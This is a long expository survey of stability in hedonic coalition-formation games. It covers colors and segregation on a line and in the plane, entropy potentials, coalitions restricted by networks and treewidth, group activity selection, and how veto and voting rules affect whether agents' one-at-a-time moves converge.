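Suppose the first step includes all the willing red agents. Any red agent still alone then prefers that to a mixed pair, so it vetoes blue newcomers. No member of the large coalition would prefer to be with only its own color, because each liked the coalition at least as much when it entered and has accepted every change since. The original members also like the coalition at least as much as an even mix. A red agent who joined later would rather be alone than in a mixed pair, and a blue agent who joined later can't form such a pair because the red agent would refuse. The partition is therefore individually stable.

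The result may still be poor. Suppose four blue agents and one red agent all like being together best, but the blue agents would rather be alone than in an even mix. The simpler algorithm leaves each agent in a group of its own, while the older algorithm puts them all together. In simulations with equal numbers of each color, the older algorithm also gave agents higher average satisfaction for two of the three kinds of random preferences that Boehmer and Elkind tried.

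With three colors, an individually stable partition is no longer guaranteed to exist. For example, there is none if each agent in the earlier ring of three has its own color. With five or more colors, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

In these results, agents can distinguish between the other colors. If agents care only about their own color's share, an individually stable partition may still not exist when there are many colors. If every agent has its own color, that share is 1/s in a group of size s, so any anonymous game can be written this way. The 15-agent example of Brandt and colleagues thus becomes a game with 15 colors and no individually stable partition.

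Ganian and colleagues looked for tractable cases with several colors. If there are few colors and only small groups are allowed, the running time is linear in n, but with an enormous constant. If there are few colors and either few different rankings or few groups with more than one member, the running time is still polynomial, but the exponent depends on those limits. In each case, both limits are necessary. The results are the same for Nash and individual stability.

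### Similar people and a limited number of groups

People may differ by degree, as in age or income, and prefer those close to them. Milchtaich and Winter (2001), in *Stability and Segregation in Group Formation*, study people who want the lowest possible average distance to the other members of their group. Being alone counts as distance 0. If people could always start new groups, everyone could be alone and the problem would be trivial. Milchtaich and Winter therefore allow at most m groups, as when there are only m neighborhoods, so a person can move off alone only if one is empty.

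If each person's characteristic is a number, so that people can be placed along a line, a stable partition always exists. The following procedure finds one:

1. Put each of the m − 1 people with the lowest numbers in a group of their own, and everyone else in the last group.
2. If the lowest member of a group would prefer the next group to the left, move that person there.
3. Stop when nobody wants to make such a move.

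Suppose five people with the numbers 0, 2, 3, 7 and 9 are split into two groups. The procedure starts with {0} and {2, 3, 7, 9}. Person 2 moves left, which lowers their average distance from 13/3 to 2. Person 3 then does the same, lowering theirs from 5 to 2. Person 7 stays, because moving would raise their average distance from 2 to 16/3. The result is {0, 2, 3} and {7, 9}.

The procedure works because the highest member of a group has the most to gain from moving right. Someone d units lower is d units farther from everybody in the next group, but at most d units farther on average from the others in their own group. So if the highest member doesn't want to move right, nobody else in the group does.

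At the start, nobody wants to move right, and this remains true after each move. Suppose person i moves left from group B to group A:

- Person i is now the highest member of A and doesn't want to return, so nobody in A wants to move right.
- The highest member of B has lost its most distant companion, so B has become more attractive to it.
- For the group to the left of A, A has become less attractive because its new member is farther away.

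The procedure ends when nobody wants to move left either. Groups beyond the nearest one are even farther away, so nobody wants to join them. Each person moves left at most m − 1 times, so there are at most n(m − 1) moves, or 200 with 50 people and five groups. If we know the order of the people on the line, about 800 comparisons are enough, and nobody has to report a distance.

The procedure always keeps the groups in order, but other stable partitions may not. For example, {0, 5, 5, 5}, {4, 4, 4, 9} is stable, although everyone would be better off if persons 0 and 9 changed places. If people instead minimize the distance between their own number and the average of the other members, the stable partitions are exactly those that are stable under average distance and keep the groups in order.

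### Why the plane is different

People who differ in two respects, such as age and income, can be represented as points in a plane. Milchtaich and Winter give an example with five people, two groups and no stable partition. The points are A = (0, 0), B = (0, 47), C = (55, 62), D = (101, 55) and E = (74, −34).

| Groups | Who moves | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
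| {A, B}, {C, D, E} | C | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| {A, B, C}, {D, E} | D | 93.0 | 87.6 |
| {A, B, C, D}, {E} | A | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| {B, C, D}, {A, E} | B | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| {C, D}, {A, B, E} | E | 95.6 | 95.4 |

The last move leads back to the first row. The other ten ways of forming two groups are also unstable. If all five people were together, any of them would leave for the empty place.

On a line, checking the people at the borders between groups is enough. Groups in a plane have no left-to-right order, and one member may attract a person to a group even though another member is far away.

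The averaging matters too. If people minimized their total distance to the others, a stable partition would exist in any number of dimensions, because distances are symmetric and the potential for symmetric additive games would apply. With averages, a move can make the mover better off while making the others worse off by more.

### Three measures of distance on a line

Runners training for a marathon may want partners with a similar pace, but the number of coaches limits the number of groups. De la Haye, Soheil and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, use this example to extend Milchtaich and Winter's model. Each of n agents has a number, there are at most k coalitions, and an agent's cost is one of the following:

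- its average distance to the other members
- its maximum distance to any other member
- the share of other members who are farther away than a fixed cutoff

If being alone is the worst outcome, putting everyone in one group is Nash stable under all three measures. If being alone carries no penalty, Milchtaich and Winter's procedure finds a Nash-stable partition within kn moves under each measure. De la Haye and colleagues proved this by identifying which properties of average distance the procedure relies on and showing that the other two measures have them too.

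If agents move in an arbitrary order, their moves can cycle for average distance and for the cutoff, and a single example with 12 agents and two coalitions shows both. For maximum distance, the moves always end. Suppose an agent's maximum distance falls from x to y when it moves. The members of its new coalition are at most y away from it, so its arrival can't raise anyone's maximum distance above y. Its departure can't raise the maximum distance of those left behind at all. The number of agents with a maximum distance of at least x falls, and the number at any higher value doesn't rise. If we list all agents' maximum distances from highest to lowest, each move makes the list come earlier in dictionary order, so the agents can never return to an old partition.

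This argument uses only the symmetry of distance, so it also works in a plane. For the five points above, the partition {A, B, C}, {D, E} is stable under maximum distance.

Stable partitions can be very inefficient. Suppose agents minimize average distance, their numbers are 0 (four times), 6 (twice) and 10 (twice), and at most three groups are allowed. Then {0, 0}, {0, 0}, {6, 6, 10, 10} is stable, although grouping equal numbers would reduce every agent's average distance to zero. In other cases, the partition with the lowest sum of average distances isn't stable. For the numbers 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8 and two groups, that partition is {1, 1, 1}, {4, 6, 8, 8}, but the agent with number 4 would lower its average distance from 10/3 to 3 by joining the first group.

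### A potential based on entropy

*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) studies games with n players of q types, where each player chooses a location from its own list of permitted ones. A player's utility is the number of players of other types at its location divided by the number of its own type, counting itself. Either all players want to maximize this ratio, or all want to minimize it. In the first case, for example, bakers want to be near many millers but few other bakers, and millers want to be near many bakers but few other millers.

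The potential Φ is based on the number of ways to order the players at each location in a line, treating players of the same type as identical. If location s has nₛ players, of whom nₛʲ are of type j, there are nₛ! / (nₛ¹! × … × nₛ^q!) such orderings. Φ is the sum of the logarithms of these numbers over all locations. It is approximately the sum of each location's number of players times its entropy, a measure of how mixed its types are.

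When a baker moves to a location with b bakers among N players, the number of patterns there is multiplied by (N + 1)/(b + 1), which is 1 divided by the bakers' new share. At the location the baker leaves, the number is multiplied by the bakers' old share. The total number of patterns therefore rises exactly when bakers, including the newcomer, make up a smaller share at the new location than they did at the old one, which is also when the baker's utility rises.

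In an example from the paper, eight bakers and ten millers choose between locations V and W. The table shows one possible sequence of moves from their initial positions.

| Move | Bakers and millers at V | Bakers and millers at W | Mover's utility | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 5 and 7 | 3 and 3 | – | 792 × 20 = 15,840 |
| A baker goes to V | 6 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 1 → 7/6 | 1,716 × 10 = 17,160 |
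| A miller goes to V | 6 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 2/3 → 3/4 | 3,003 × 6 = 18,018 |
| A baker goes to V | 7 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 1 → 8/7 | 6,435 × 3 = 19,305 |
| A miller goes to V | 7 and 9 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 → 7/9 | 11,440 × 2 = 22,880 |
| A baker goes to V | 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 1 → 9/8 | 24,310 × 1 = 24,310 |
| The last miller goes to V | 8 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 → 4/5 | 43,758 |

Everyone is now at V, and nobody gains by moving to W alone. An even split, with four bakers and five millers at each location, is also stable, although it has only 15,876 patterns.

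If all players instead want their own type's share to be as high as possible, every improving move lowers Φ. In both cases, Φ lies between 0 and n log q. The shares that a mover compares are ratios of whole numbers no larger than n, so each move changes the number of patterns by a factor of at least 1 + 1/n². Alimi and colleagues conclude that any sequence of improving moves ends after a polynomial number of moves, at most on the order of n³ log q. With 50 players and two types, the limit is fewer than 87,000. Players only need to compare locations, and nobody has to calculate Φ.

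All players must want the same thing. If some seek their own type and others avoid it, the two-agent pursuit can occur. But the permitted locations can differ from player to player. Researchers had already found an algorithm for bakers and millers when only the bakers' choices are restricted, but they didn't know whether the game had a potential. Entropy is a potential for this game, even when the millers' choices are also restricted.

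The same potential works if players want to be among their own type but stop caring once that type's share of their group reaches some threshold. Earlier work guaranteed a stable outcome only for thresholds up to one half. Every improving move still takes the player to a group with a larger share of their own type, so Alimi and colleagues were able to extend the guarantee to all thresholds and to more than two types.

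## Does it help if only connected groups can form?

When agents who like similar company stand along a line, a stable partition is easy to find because only the agents at the borders between groups matter. A communication network can have the same effect, whatever the agents' preferences are. If the network is a path, an algorithm can find a Nash-stable partition, or show that none exists, using only comparisons between groups. If every agent is linked to a single central agent, deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete again.

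### Networks that limit coalitions

Igarashi and Elkind study hedonic games in which a coalition can form only if it is connected, meaning that a chain of links within the coalition joins any two members. In a network of gas pipelines, for example, two cities without a direct connection can trade only if the cities between them take part.

An outcome is a partition into connected coalitions. An agent can join another coalition if it is linked to at least one member, and it can always form a coalition by itself. It may leave its coalition even if this disconnects the remaining agents.

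A network rules out some moves, which can make a partition stable. The earlier ring of three agents, in which each prefers the next, has no stable partition. But if the network is the path 1–2–3, then {1}, {2, 3} is stable because agent 3 can no longer leave agent 2 for agent 1.

A network can also eliminate every stable partition, because it restricts which coalitions can form. In another earlier example, agent 2 pursues agent 1, and the partition {1, 3}, {2} is stable because agents 1 and 3 both like {1, 3} best. On the path 1–2–3, agents 1 and 3 can't form a pair, and no stable partition is left.

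Igarashi and Elkind's parliament with three parties also has no Nash-stable partition. The left and the right can't form a coalition without the centrists.

- Left: with the centrists ≻ alone ≻ all three
- Centrists: all three ∼ with the left ≻ with the right ∼ alone
- Right: all three ∼ with the centrists ≻ alone

If all three are together, the left leaves. If the left and the centrists are together, the right joins them. In the other two partitions the left is alone, and the centrists join it.

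### An algorithm for paths

On a path, every coalition is an interval of consecutive agents. With 50 agents there are only 1,275 intervals but about 563 trillion partitions, because each of the 49 links can either join two neighbors in the same coalition or separate two coalitions.

Only the agents at the ends of an interval can move to another coalition. A partition is therefore Nash stable if it passes two tests:

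- No agent would rather be alone.
- At each border, neither of the two agents next to it would rather be in the interval on the other side.

The second test involves only two intervals at a time, so an algorithm can work from left to right and keep track of only the latest interval. This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones in a table.

The table has an entry f(i, j) for each interval {i, …, j}. The entry is "yes" if agents 1 to j, considered without the rest, have a stable partition whose last interval is {i, …, j}. This is the case when

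- no member of {i, …, j} would rather be alone, and
- either i = 1, or some earlier entry f(h, i − 1) is "yes" and the border between {h, …, i − 1} and {i, …, j} passes the second test.

The game has a Nash-stable partition exactly when f(i, n) is "yes" for some i. To recover the partition, the algorithm records which earlier interval led to each "yes" and traces the intervals back from the end.

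Suppose four agents on a path have these preferences, and like any coalition not listed less than being alone:

- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1}
- agent 2: {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {2}
- agent 3: {2, 3} ≻ {3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {3}
- agent 4: {3, 4} ≻ {4}

| Last interval | Reason | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | Nobody comes before it | Yes |
| {1, 2} | Nobody comes before it | Yes |
| {2} | After {1}, agent 1 would join agent 2 | No |
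| {1, 2, 3} | Nobody comes before it | Yes |
| {2, 3} | After {1}, agent 1 would join agents 2 and 3 | No |
| {3} | After {1, 2}, agent 2 would join agent 3 | No |
| {3, 4} | After {1, 2}, nobody would cross the border | Yes |
| {4} | After {1, 2, 3}, agent 3 would join agent 4 | No |
| {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} | Some members would rather be alone | No |

The only "yes" for an interval ending with agent 4 is {3, 4}, and the interval before it is {1, 2}. So {1, 2}, {3, 4} is the only Nash-stable partition. If agent 3 instead preferred {1, 2, 3} to {3, 4}, and agent 4 preferred being with everybody to being alone, all four entries for intervals ending with agent 4 would be "no", and the algorithm would report that no stable partition exists.

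Testing all intervals and borders takes at most n²(n + 1)/2 comparisons, or 63,750 for 50 agents, and a preference oracle can answer all of them.

### From paths to trees

The method also works on any acyclic network. It chooses a root and works from the leaves toward the root, with one table entry for each connected coalition. If a coalition borders several branches, the method can check each branch separately, because only the two agents joined by a link can move across it.

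Igarashi and Elkind's general bound is on the order of n²s² comparisons, where s, the number of connected coalitions, depends heavily on the network's shape. With 50 agents, a path has 1,275 connected coalitions, and a tree with three arms of 16, 16 and 17 agents around a center has 5,627. A star, in which 49 agents have links only to the center, has about 563 trillion, because the center can form a coalition with any set of the others.

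A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid this problem. Igarashi and Elkind proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete on a star, even for additively separable games. They start from the problem of deciding whether a graph contains t vertices that are all linked to one another. A simplified version of their game has a center, a recluse and one agent for each vertex:

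| Agent | Numbers it gives |
|---|---|
| Center | t to the recluse, 1 to each vertex agent |
| Recluse | −1 to the center |
| Vertex agent | −1 to each vertex agent it is not linked to in the graph |

All other numbers are 0. The recluse must be alone in a Nash-stable partition, so the center could always get t by joining it. The center stays away only if it is already with at least t vertex agents, and these must all be linked to one another, or some would leave. Conversely, if the graph has t vertices that are all linked to one another, the partition that groups their agents with the center and leaves everyone else alone is Nash stable.

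### Symmetric weights on a network

A Nash-stable partition always exists in symmetric additive games without a network. Igarashi and Elkind assume this guarantee carries over to networks, but it fails on a path of three agents where c is between a and b and the weights are w(a, b) = 10, w(a, c) = 1 and w(b, c) = −2.

| Partition | A Nash deviation |
|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | a joins c and gains 1 |
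| {a, c}, {b} | b joins them and gains 8 |
| {b, c}, {a} | b leaves and gains 2 |
| {a, b, c} | c leaves and gains 1 |

Without the network, the partition {a, b}, {c} would be stable. The usual potential argument assumes that the agents left behind stay together. Here, c's departure separates a and b, so the potential falls even though c gains.

Some symmetric games on stars are guaranteed to have a Nash-stable partition. If friendship is mutual and agents are averse to enemies, we can build one by starting with the center and adding agents who are friends with every current member until nobody else qualifies.

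### Vetoes make acyclic networks easy

If members can veto newcomers, every game on an acyclic network has a stable partition, however many connected coalitions there are. Igarashi and Elkind find an individually stable partition with on the order of n⁴ comparisons. Their algorithm also works toward a root, but it keeps only one tentative coalition for each agent:

1. The agent chooses between being alone and joining the tentative coalition of an agent just below it, provided that the members accept.
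2. Agents just below the resulting coalition may join one at a time, if they want to and no member objects. Anyone they leave behind returns to an earlier tentative coalition.

In the parliament, let the left be the root. The right starts alone. The centrists are indifferent between being alone and joining the right, so suppose they stay alone. The right then joins them, and they don't object. The left prefers being alone to joining the two. The centrists then leave the right to join the left, which accepts. The right would like to follow, but the left refuses. The left and the centrists end up together and the right alone, which is individually stable.

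The algorithm works because agents who have joined a coalition can veto any newcomer who would make them worse off. Choices made lower in the tree therefore remain good enough, and the algorithm doesn't have to track every possible coalition.

The condition on the network is also necessary, because for any network with a cycle, Igarashi and Elkind construct preferences for which no individually stable partition exists. The earlier ring is an example for a cycle of three. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) notes that restricting preferences can restore the guarantee. For instance, if agents assign positive values to some neighbors and zero to everyone else, nobody gains by leaving a coalition of everyone they can reach through the network.

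### Who cares about whom

A network can restrict which coalitions form without restricting whom agents care about. In the hardness proof for stars, the vertex agents have no links to one another in the network, but they care a great deal about who else is in the center's coalition.

*Graphical Hedonic Games of Bounded Treewidth* (Peters, 2016) uses a graph to describe agents' preferences. Any coalition can form, whether or not the graph connects its members. Two agents are linked in this dependency graph if at least one of them cares whether the other is in its coalition. In an additive game, this means that at least one assigns the other a nonzero value.

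Every hedonic game has a dependency graph, but the graph helps only if it has few links. If agents care about coalition size, for example, everyone may be linked to everyone else.

Peters studied graphs with small maximum degree Δ and small treewidth t. The maximum degree is the largest number of neighbors any agent has. The treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To calculate it, we cover the graph with overlapping groups of agents, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree so that any two linked agents share a bag and the bags containing any given agent are connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, for the arrangement that minimizes this number. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and a graph in which every two of the n agents are linked has treewidth n − 1.

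Small bags are useful because each one separates the agents on one side of it from those on the other. An algorithm can move through the tree of bags and store only how the agents near the current bag are grouped, much as the path algorithm stores only the last interval.

Peters proved that for any fixed limits on treewidth and degree, an algorithm can decide in time linear in n whether a Nash-stable partition exists. The proof expresses stability as a logical formula and applies a general theorem about such formulas on graphs of bounded treewidth. The running time grows so fast with the two limits that Peters regarded the theorem as proof that an algorithm exists, not as a source of a usable one.

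He therefore also proposed faster algorithms that run in time roughly 2^(tΔ⁵) · n, or 2^(tΔ²) · n if coalitions must be connected in the dependency graph. Hanaka and Lampis (2022), in *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited*, found a gap in the argument. The algorithms record which linked agents near a given agent share a coalition. But two of the agent's neighbors may be in the same coalition only through a chain of links that runs through a distant part of the graph, which local information can't show.

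### Replacing coalitions with colors

Hanaka and Lampis gave a correct algorithm for additive games. They replace coalitions with a limited number of colors. Each agent's total value for neighbors of its own color must be at least zero and at least as high as its total for neighbors of any other color.

Two coalitions can have the same color if they are far enough apart that no agent could mistake them for one coalition. Suppose 50 agents stand in a line and each cares only about its immediate neighbors. Three colors are enough, because an agent and its two neighbors belong to at most three coalitions. Agents 1 and 4 can have the same color without being in the same coalition, since no agent cares about both of them.

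In general, about tΔ colors are enough. The algorithm has to consider the colors of about tΔ agents at a time, namely those in a bag and their neighbors. This gives a running time of

(tΔ)^O(tΔ) × a polynomial in n and the length of the weights,

where O(tΔ) means at most a constant times tΔ.

Hanaka and Lampis also proved that this running time is essentially the best possible under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving satisfiability problems with n variables takes time exponential in n. If the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly than tΔ. The 2^O(t) running time that Peters had claimed is then impossible even if the degree is fixed. If the treewidth is fixed instead, the running time must still grow in the corresponding way with Δ.

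This is because an agent's neighbors can be grouped in many ways. Ten neighbors can be divided into coalitions in 115,975 ways, compared with 1,024 ways to choose which of them join the agent's coalition. The lower-bound proofs use these groupings to encode the values of many logical variables at once.

Peters argued that a limit on degree is natural for social networks, because people may be able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. But (tΔ)^(tΔ) is already 10²⁰⁰ when Δ = 100 and t = 1, so these algorithms are more promising when each agent cares about only a few others.

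### Stars of preferences

Limiting the treewidth of the dependency graph does not by itself make it easy to decide whether a Nash-stable partition exists. Peters proved that this is NP-hard even when the graph is a star, if logical formulas describe the preferences. He left open whether additive games are easier, and Hanaka and Lampis showed that they are not.

Their proof starts from 3n whole numbers that add up to nT, each strictly between T/4 and T/2. The problem is to divide them into n groups of three, each with sum T. In the game, a pursuer at the center gives these values to the others:

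- T to a companion, who likes the pursuer
- 2T to each of n attractive agents
- −a to an agent for each number a

The attractive agents and the number agents all dislike the pursuer and are indifferent to everyone else.

In a Nash-stable partition, the pursuer and the companion are a pair, so the pursuer gets T and no other coalition can be worth more than T to it. All the other agents together are worth 2nT − nT = nT to the pursuer. At most n coalitions contain an attractive agent, and any coalition without one has a negative value. The values can therefore add up to nT only if there are exactly n coalitions, each worth T. Each coalition then contains one attractive agent and numbers that sum to T, and the limits on the numbers mean that it must contain three of them.

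For example, with T = 20 and the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, we can put one attractive agent with 6, 6 and 8 and the other with 6, 7 and 7. Each coalition is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the pursuer, so the pursuer has no reason to leave the companion. With 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, no partition is stable, because no two of the other numbers add up to the 11 required to bring 9 to 20.

These coalitions contain agents who are linked only through the pursuer, who isn't a member. If coalitions must also be connected in the dependency graph, the problem on a star becomes easy. Every agent who likes the center must be in its coalition, and every agent who dislikes it must be alone. We add the indifferent agents whom the center likes. Then we only have to check whether the center would rather be alone or with an agent left out of its coalition.

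| What the star describes | Deciding whether an additive game has a Nash-stable partition |
|---|---|
| Which coalitions can form | NP-complete |
| Who cares about whom | NP-complete |
| Both | Polynomial |

For connected coalitions on more general dependency graphs, Hanaka and Lampis give an algorithm that runs in time (nW)^O(t²), where n is the number of agents, W is the largest absolute value of a weight, and t is the treewidth. This is polynomial if the treewidth is fixed and the weights are small. With large weights, the problem is NP-hard even if every link includes at least one of two particular agents.

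### Activities on a network

Finding a Nash-stable assignment of agents to activities on a network is easier if several groups can do the same activity at once. For this case, *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether such an assignment exists on any acyclic network, including a star. Agents care only about the activity and the number of participants, so the algorithm can record a group's activity, its final size and how many of its members are in the part of the tree already processed, without recording who they are. With 50 agents and 10 activities, the table of these records has at most 1.25 million entries.

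The same algorithm works for anonymous hedonic games, so Ballester's hardness result no longer applies to them if the agents form coalitions along an acyclic network.

If only one group can do each activity, the problem is NP-complete even on paths, stars, and networks whose separate pieces have at most four agents each. Distant groups compete for the same activities, so an algorithm can't treat different parts of the network separately. An individually stable assignment may not exist either, even on a path of three agents.

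The proof for paths starts from the problem of choosing k links with different colors and no shared endpoints in a path whose links have q colors. Each color becomes an activity, and each link and endpoint becomes an agent. A link's agent and the agents for its two endpoints want to do the activity of the link's color as a group of three. Another q − k agents would do any activity alone, and each activity has a pair of agents like those in the two-agent pursuit.

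Unless someone outside an activity's pair does that activity, the pair makes every assignment unstable, so others must do all q activities. The q − k extra agents can do at most one activity each, so groups of three must do at least k of the activities. These groups correspond to the required links.

The problem is easier when there are few activities. On an acyclic network with n agents and p activities, the paper's algorithm uses a table with at most p × 4ᵖ × n³ entries, so for a fixed p the table's size is polynomial in n. The factor 4ᵖ is 256 for four activities and about a million for 10. In 2017, Gupta and colleagues extended this result to networks of bounded treewidth and improved the running time. On networks where every agent is linked to every other, a similar algorithm whose running time grows exponentially only in p is unlikely to exist.

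## What happens if agents simply move one at a time?

Most of the algorithms so far assume an organizer who learns the agents' preferences, computes a stable partition and assigns the agents to their coalitions. Without an organizer, agents might start from some partition and take turns making Nash deviations until nobody wants to move, a process called the Nash dynamics. The agents are short-sighted, since each moves whenever that immediately improves its own situation, whatever the others may do next.

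If the moves stop, the partition is Nash stable, but they may not stop. This raises four separate questions:

- Does the game have a stable partition?
- Does some sequence of moves lead from the starting partition to a stable one? Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, call this possible convergence.
- Does every sequence of moves end? They call this necessary convergence.
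- How many moves can a sequence take?

If every sequence of moves ends, then some sequence reaches a stable partition, and so a stable partition exists. Two games with three agents show that neither implication holds in reverse.

### Stable partitions that agents may miss

In the first game, the agents have these rankings:

- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {2}
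- agent 3: {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {3}

The partition with all three agents together is Nash stable, because no agent wants to be alone. Suppose the agents start alone and agents 1 and 2 form a pair. Agent 3 now wants to join the pair, and agent 2 wants to leave it to join agent 3. If agent 3 moves, the process ends. If agent 2 moves, agent 1 is left alone and the situation is the same with the agents' roles rotated, so the agents can cycle through the three pairs forever. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, each move has a one in two chance of ending the process, so it takes two more moves on average. Moving in random order also gets the agents out of Milchtaich's cycle in the activity games.

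In the second game, from Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, each agent likes only one coalition and dislikes all others equally. Agent 1 likes {1, 2}, agent 2 likes {2, 3} and agent 3 likes {1, 3}. The partition with all three agents together is again Nash stable, because an agent who left would still be in a coalition it dislikes. But no agent gains by joining a pair, so agents who start alone never reach that partition. They cycle through the three pairs, and no agent can ever break the cycle by making a different move.

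| Game, with everyone alone at the start | A stable partition exists | Some sequence reaches one | Every sequence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent pursuit | No | No | No |
| Each agent likes only one pair | Yes | No | No |
| The three rankings above | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetric additive games | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How consent changes the outcome

Every sequence of moves that a consent rule allows is also possible without the rule, so if all sequences of Nash deviations end, all sequences with consent end too. When Nash deviations can cycle, a consent rule may block the cycle, but it may also block the way out. Both happen with the three rankings above:

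| Who must not lose from a move | What happens if everyone starts alone |
|---|---|
| Nobody else matters | The agents may end up all together or cycle |
| Members of the joined coalition | The agents always cycle |
| Members of the abandoned coalition | The agents are all together after two moves |
| Members of both coalitions | A pair and a lone agent remain after one move |

With an entry veto, agent 1 refuses to let agent 3 join the pair {1, 2}, but agent 3 is willing to accept agent 2. The agents can then no longer reach the only stable partition that was available to them. With an exit veto, agent 1 stops agent 2 from leaving, and agent 3 joins them.

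If members of both the coalition an agent leaves and the one it joins can veto moves that would make them worse off, the moves eventually end in every hedonic game, because each move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off. A partition that allows no such moves is contractually individually stable.

Agents may also vote on a move. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe studied rules that allow it if at least as many of the affected agents gain as lose. In the example, a vote in the joined coalition wouldn't keep agent 3 out, because agent 2 would gain and agent 1 would lose. A vote in the abandoned coalition would work like a veto, because only one agent is left there to vote.

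### The Deviation Lemma

In symmetric additive games, every Nash deviation raises total utility. Without symmetry, the agents left behind may lose more than the mover gains. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe showed how to limit these losses over a whole sequence of moves, though any single move may still cause them.

Their Deviation Lemma concerns only the sizes of coalitions, so it holds for any preferences. For each move, take the size of the mover's new coalition minus the size of its old one, counting the mover in both. The sum of these differences over all moves equals

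½ × the sum, over all agents, of (size of the agent's last coalition − size of its first coalition).

This follows from counting the pairs of agents who share a coalition. An agent who leaves a coalition of size s and joins another, bringing it to size t, loses s − 1 companions and gains t − 1, so the number of pairs changes by t − s. Over a sequence of moves, these changes add up to the number of pairs in the last partition minus the number in the first. In the earlier additive game with four agents, for example, the three moves changed the mover's coalition size by +1, +2 and −1, which sum to 2, and the number of pairs rose from zero to two.

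There are at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum lies between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2. With 50 agents, it cannot exceed 1,225, however many moves they make.

Suppose that members can veto newcomers, and that all agents value each friend at x and each enemy at a negative amount no lower than −y. A newcomer can then join only if every member regards it as a friend.

1. The t − 1 agents it joins gain x each.
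2. The s − 1 agents it leaves lose at most x each.
3. Total utility therefore changes by at least the mover's own gain plus x(t − s).

The last term may be negative for a single move. By the lemma, however, it can lower total utility by at most x·n(n − 1)/2 over the whole sequence, while the movers' gains keep adding up. Total utility has an upper limit, so the moves must end. If every move gains the mover at least Δ, the number of moves is at most

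(2y + 3x)·n(n − 1)/(2Δ).

If friends count 1 and enemies −1, that is 6,125 moves for 50 agents.

The argument requires all nonnegative values to be the same. Suppose three agents in a ring each value the next at 1 and the previous one at 0. They can cycle through the three pairs even if coalition members can veto newcomers, although the coalition of all three is stable and one move away.

With an exit veto, the same method works if all nonpositive values are equal. It also works without vetoes if there are only two different values and the two coalitions vote on each move, jointly or separately.

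### Votes on one side only

Holding a vote in only one of the two coalitions is less reliable. Suppose only the coalition that an agent wants to join votes, and ties count as approval. There are four agents, all averse to enemies. Agent 1 dislikes agent 2, agent 3 dislikes agent 4, and otherwise the agents all like each other.

Agent 1 won't stay with agent 2, and agent 3 won't stay with agent 4, so agent 1 can only be paired with agent 3 or agent 4, or be alone. If agent 1 is in a pair, agent 2 wants to join it. The vote is a tie, which is enough to let agent 2 in, and agent 1 leaves. Agent 1 must therefore be alone in any stable partition, and so must agent 3 by the same reasoning. But agents 1 and 3 like each other and would form a pair, so no partition is stable. If every member of the joined coalition had a veto instead of a vote, the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4} would be stable, because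 agent 1 would refuse agent 2 and agent 3 would refuse agent 4.

The table shows Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe's results for three kinds of games with friends and enemies. "Ends" means that every sequence from any starting partition ends after polynomially many moves. "Hard" means that a stable partition may not exist and that deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

| Consent needed | Appreciation of friends | Friends and enemies count equally | Aversion to enemies |
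|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Entry veto | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Exit veto | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Votes in both coalitions | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Vote in the joined coalition | Ends after at most n moves if everyone starts together | Hard | Hard |
| Vote in the abandoned coalition | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Games without a stable partition can be hard to find. When friends and enemies count equally, the smallest examples that Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe could construct have 23 agents if the coalition an agent leaves votes on the move, and 183 if the coalition it joins votes.

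The guarantees for vetoes depend on the limited range of values. In additive games with arbitrary values, an exit veto no longer guarantees a stable partition, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Requiring votes in both coalitions does not guarantee a stable partition either, as a five-agent counterexample shows.

### When the starting point matters

Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski studied moves with an entry veto in other kinds of games. They showed that in single-peaked anonymous games, any order of moves works from every starting partition. If there are no ties, counting pairs also helps bound the number of moves. The agents make at most n² moves to larger coalitions, and each of these adds at most n − 1 pairs. Every move to a smaller coalition removes at least one pair, so there are at most n(n − 1)/2 + n²(n − 1) such moves. For 50 agents, the two limits add up to 126,225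 moves.

Moves can cycle even when preferences are almost single-peaked. In one example with seven agents, swapping sizes 4 and 5 would make the preferences single-peaked. A stable partition exists, but agents 1 and 2 can move back and forth between two groups forever, whether all agents start alone or together in one group.

In games with two colors, an individually stable partition always exists, but agents may not reach it. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski proved that the moves end, after at most on the order of n⁵ steps, under four conditions:

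- Preferences are single-peaked.
- Preferences have no ties.
- Everyone starts alone.
- Nobody joins a coalition made up entirely of its own color.

If any one of these conditions fails, the agents can cycle. In one game with ten agents, a red agent and a blue agent move among three groups forever. Only one move is possible at each step, so even a random order can't break the cycle. Boehmer and Elkind found in extensive simulations that sequences of such moves tend to end, so cycles may be rare in random games.

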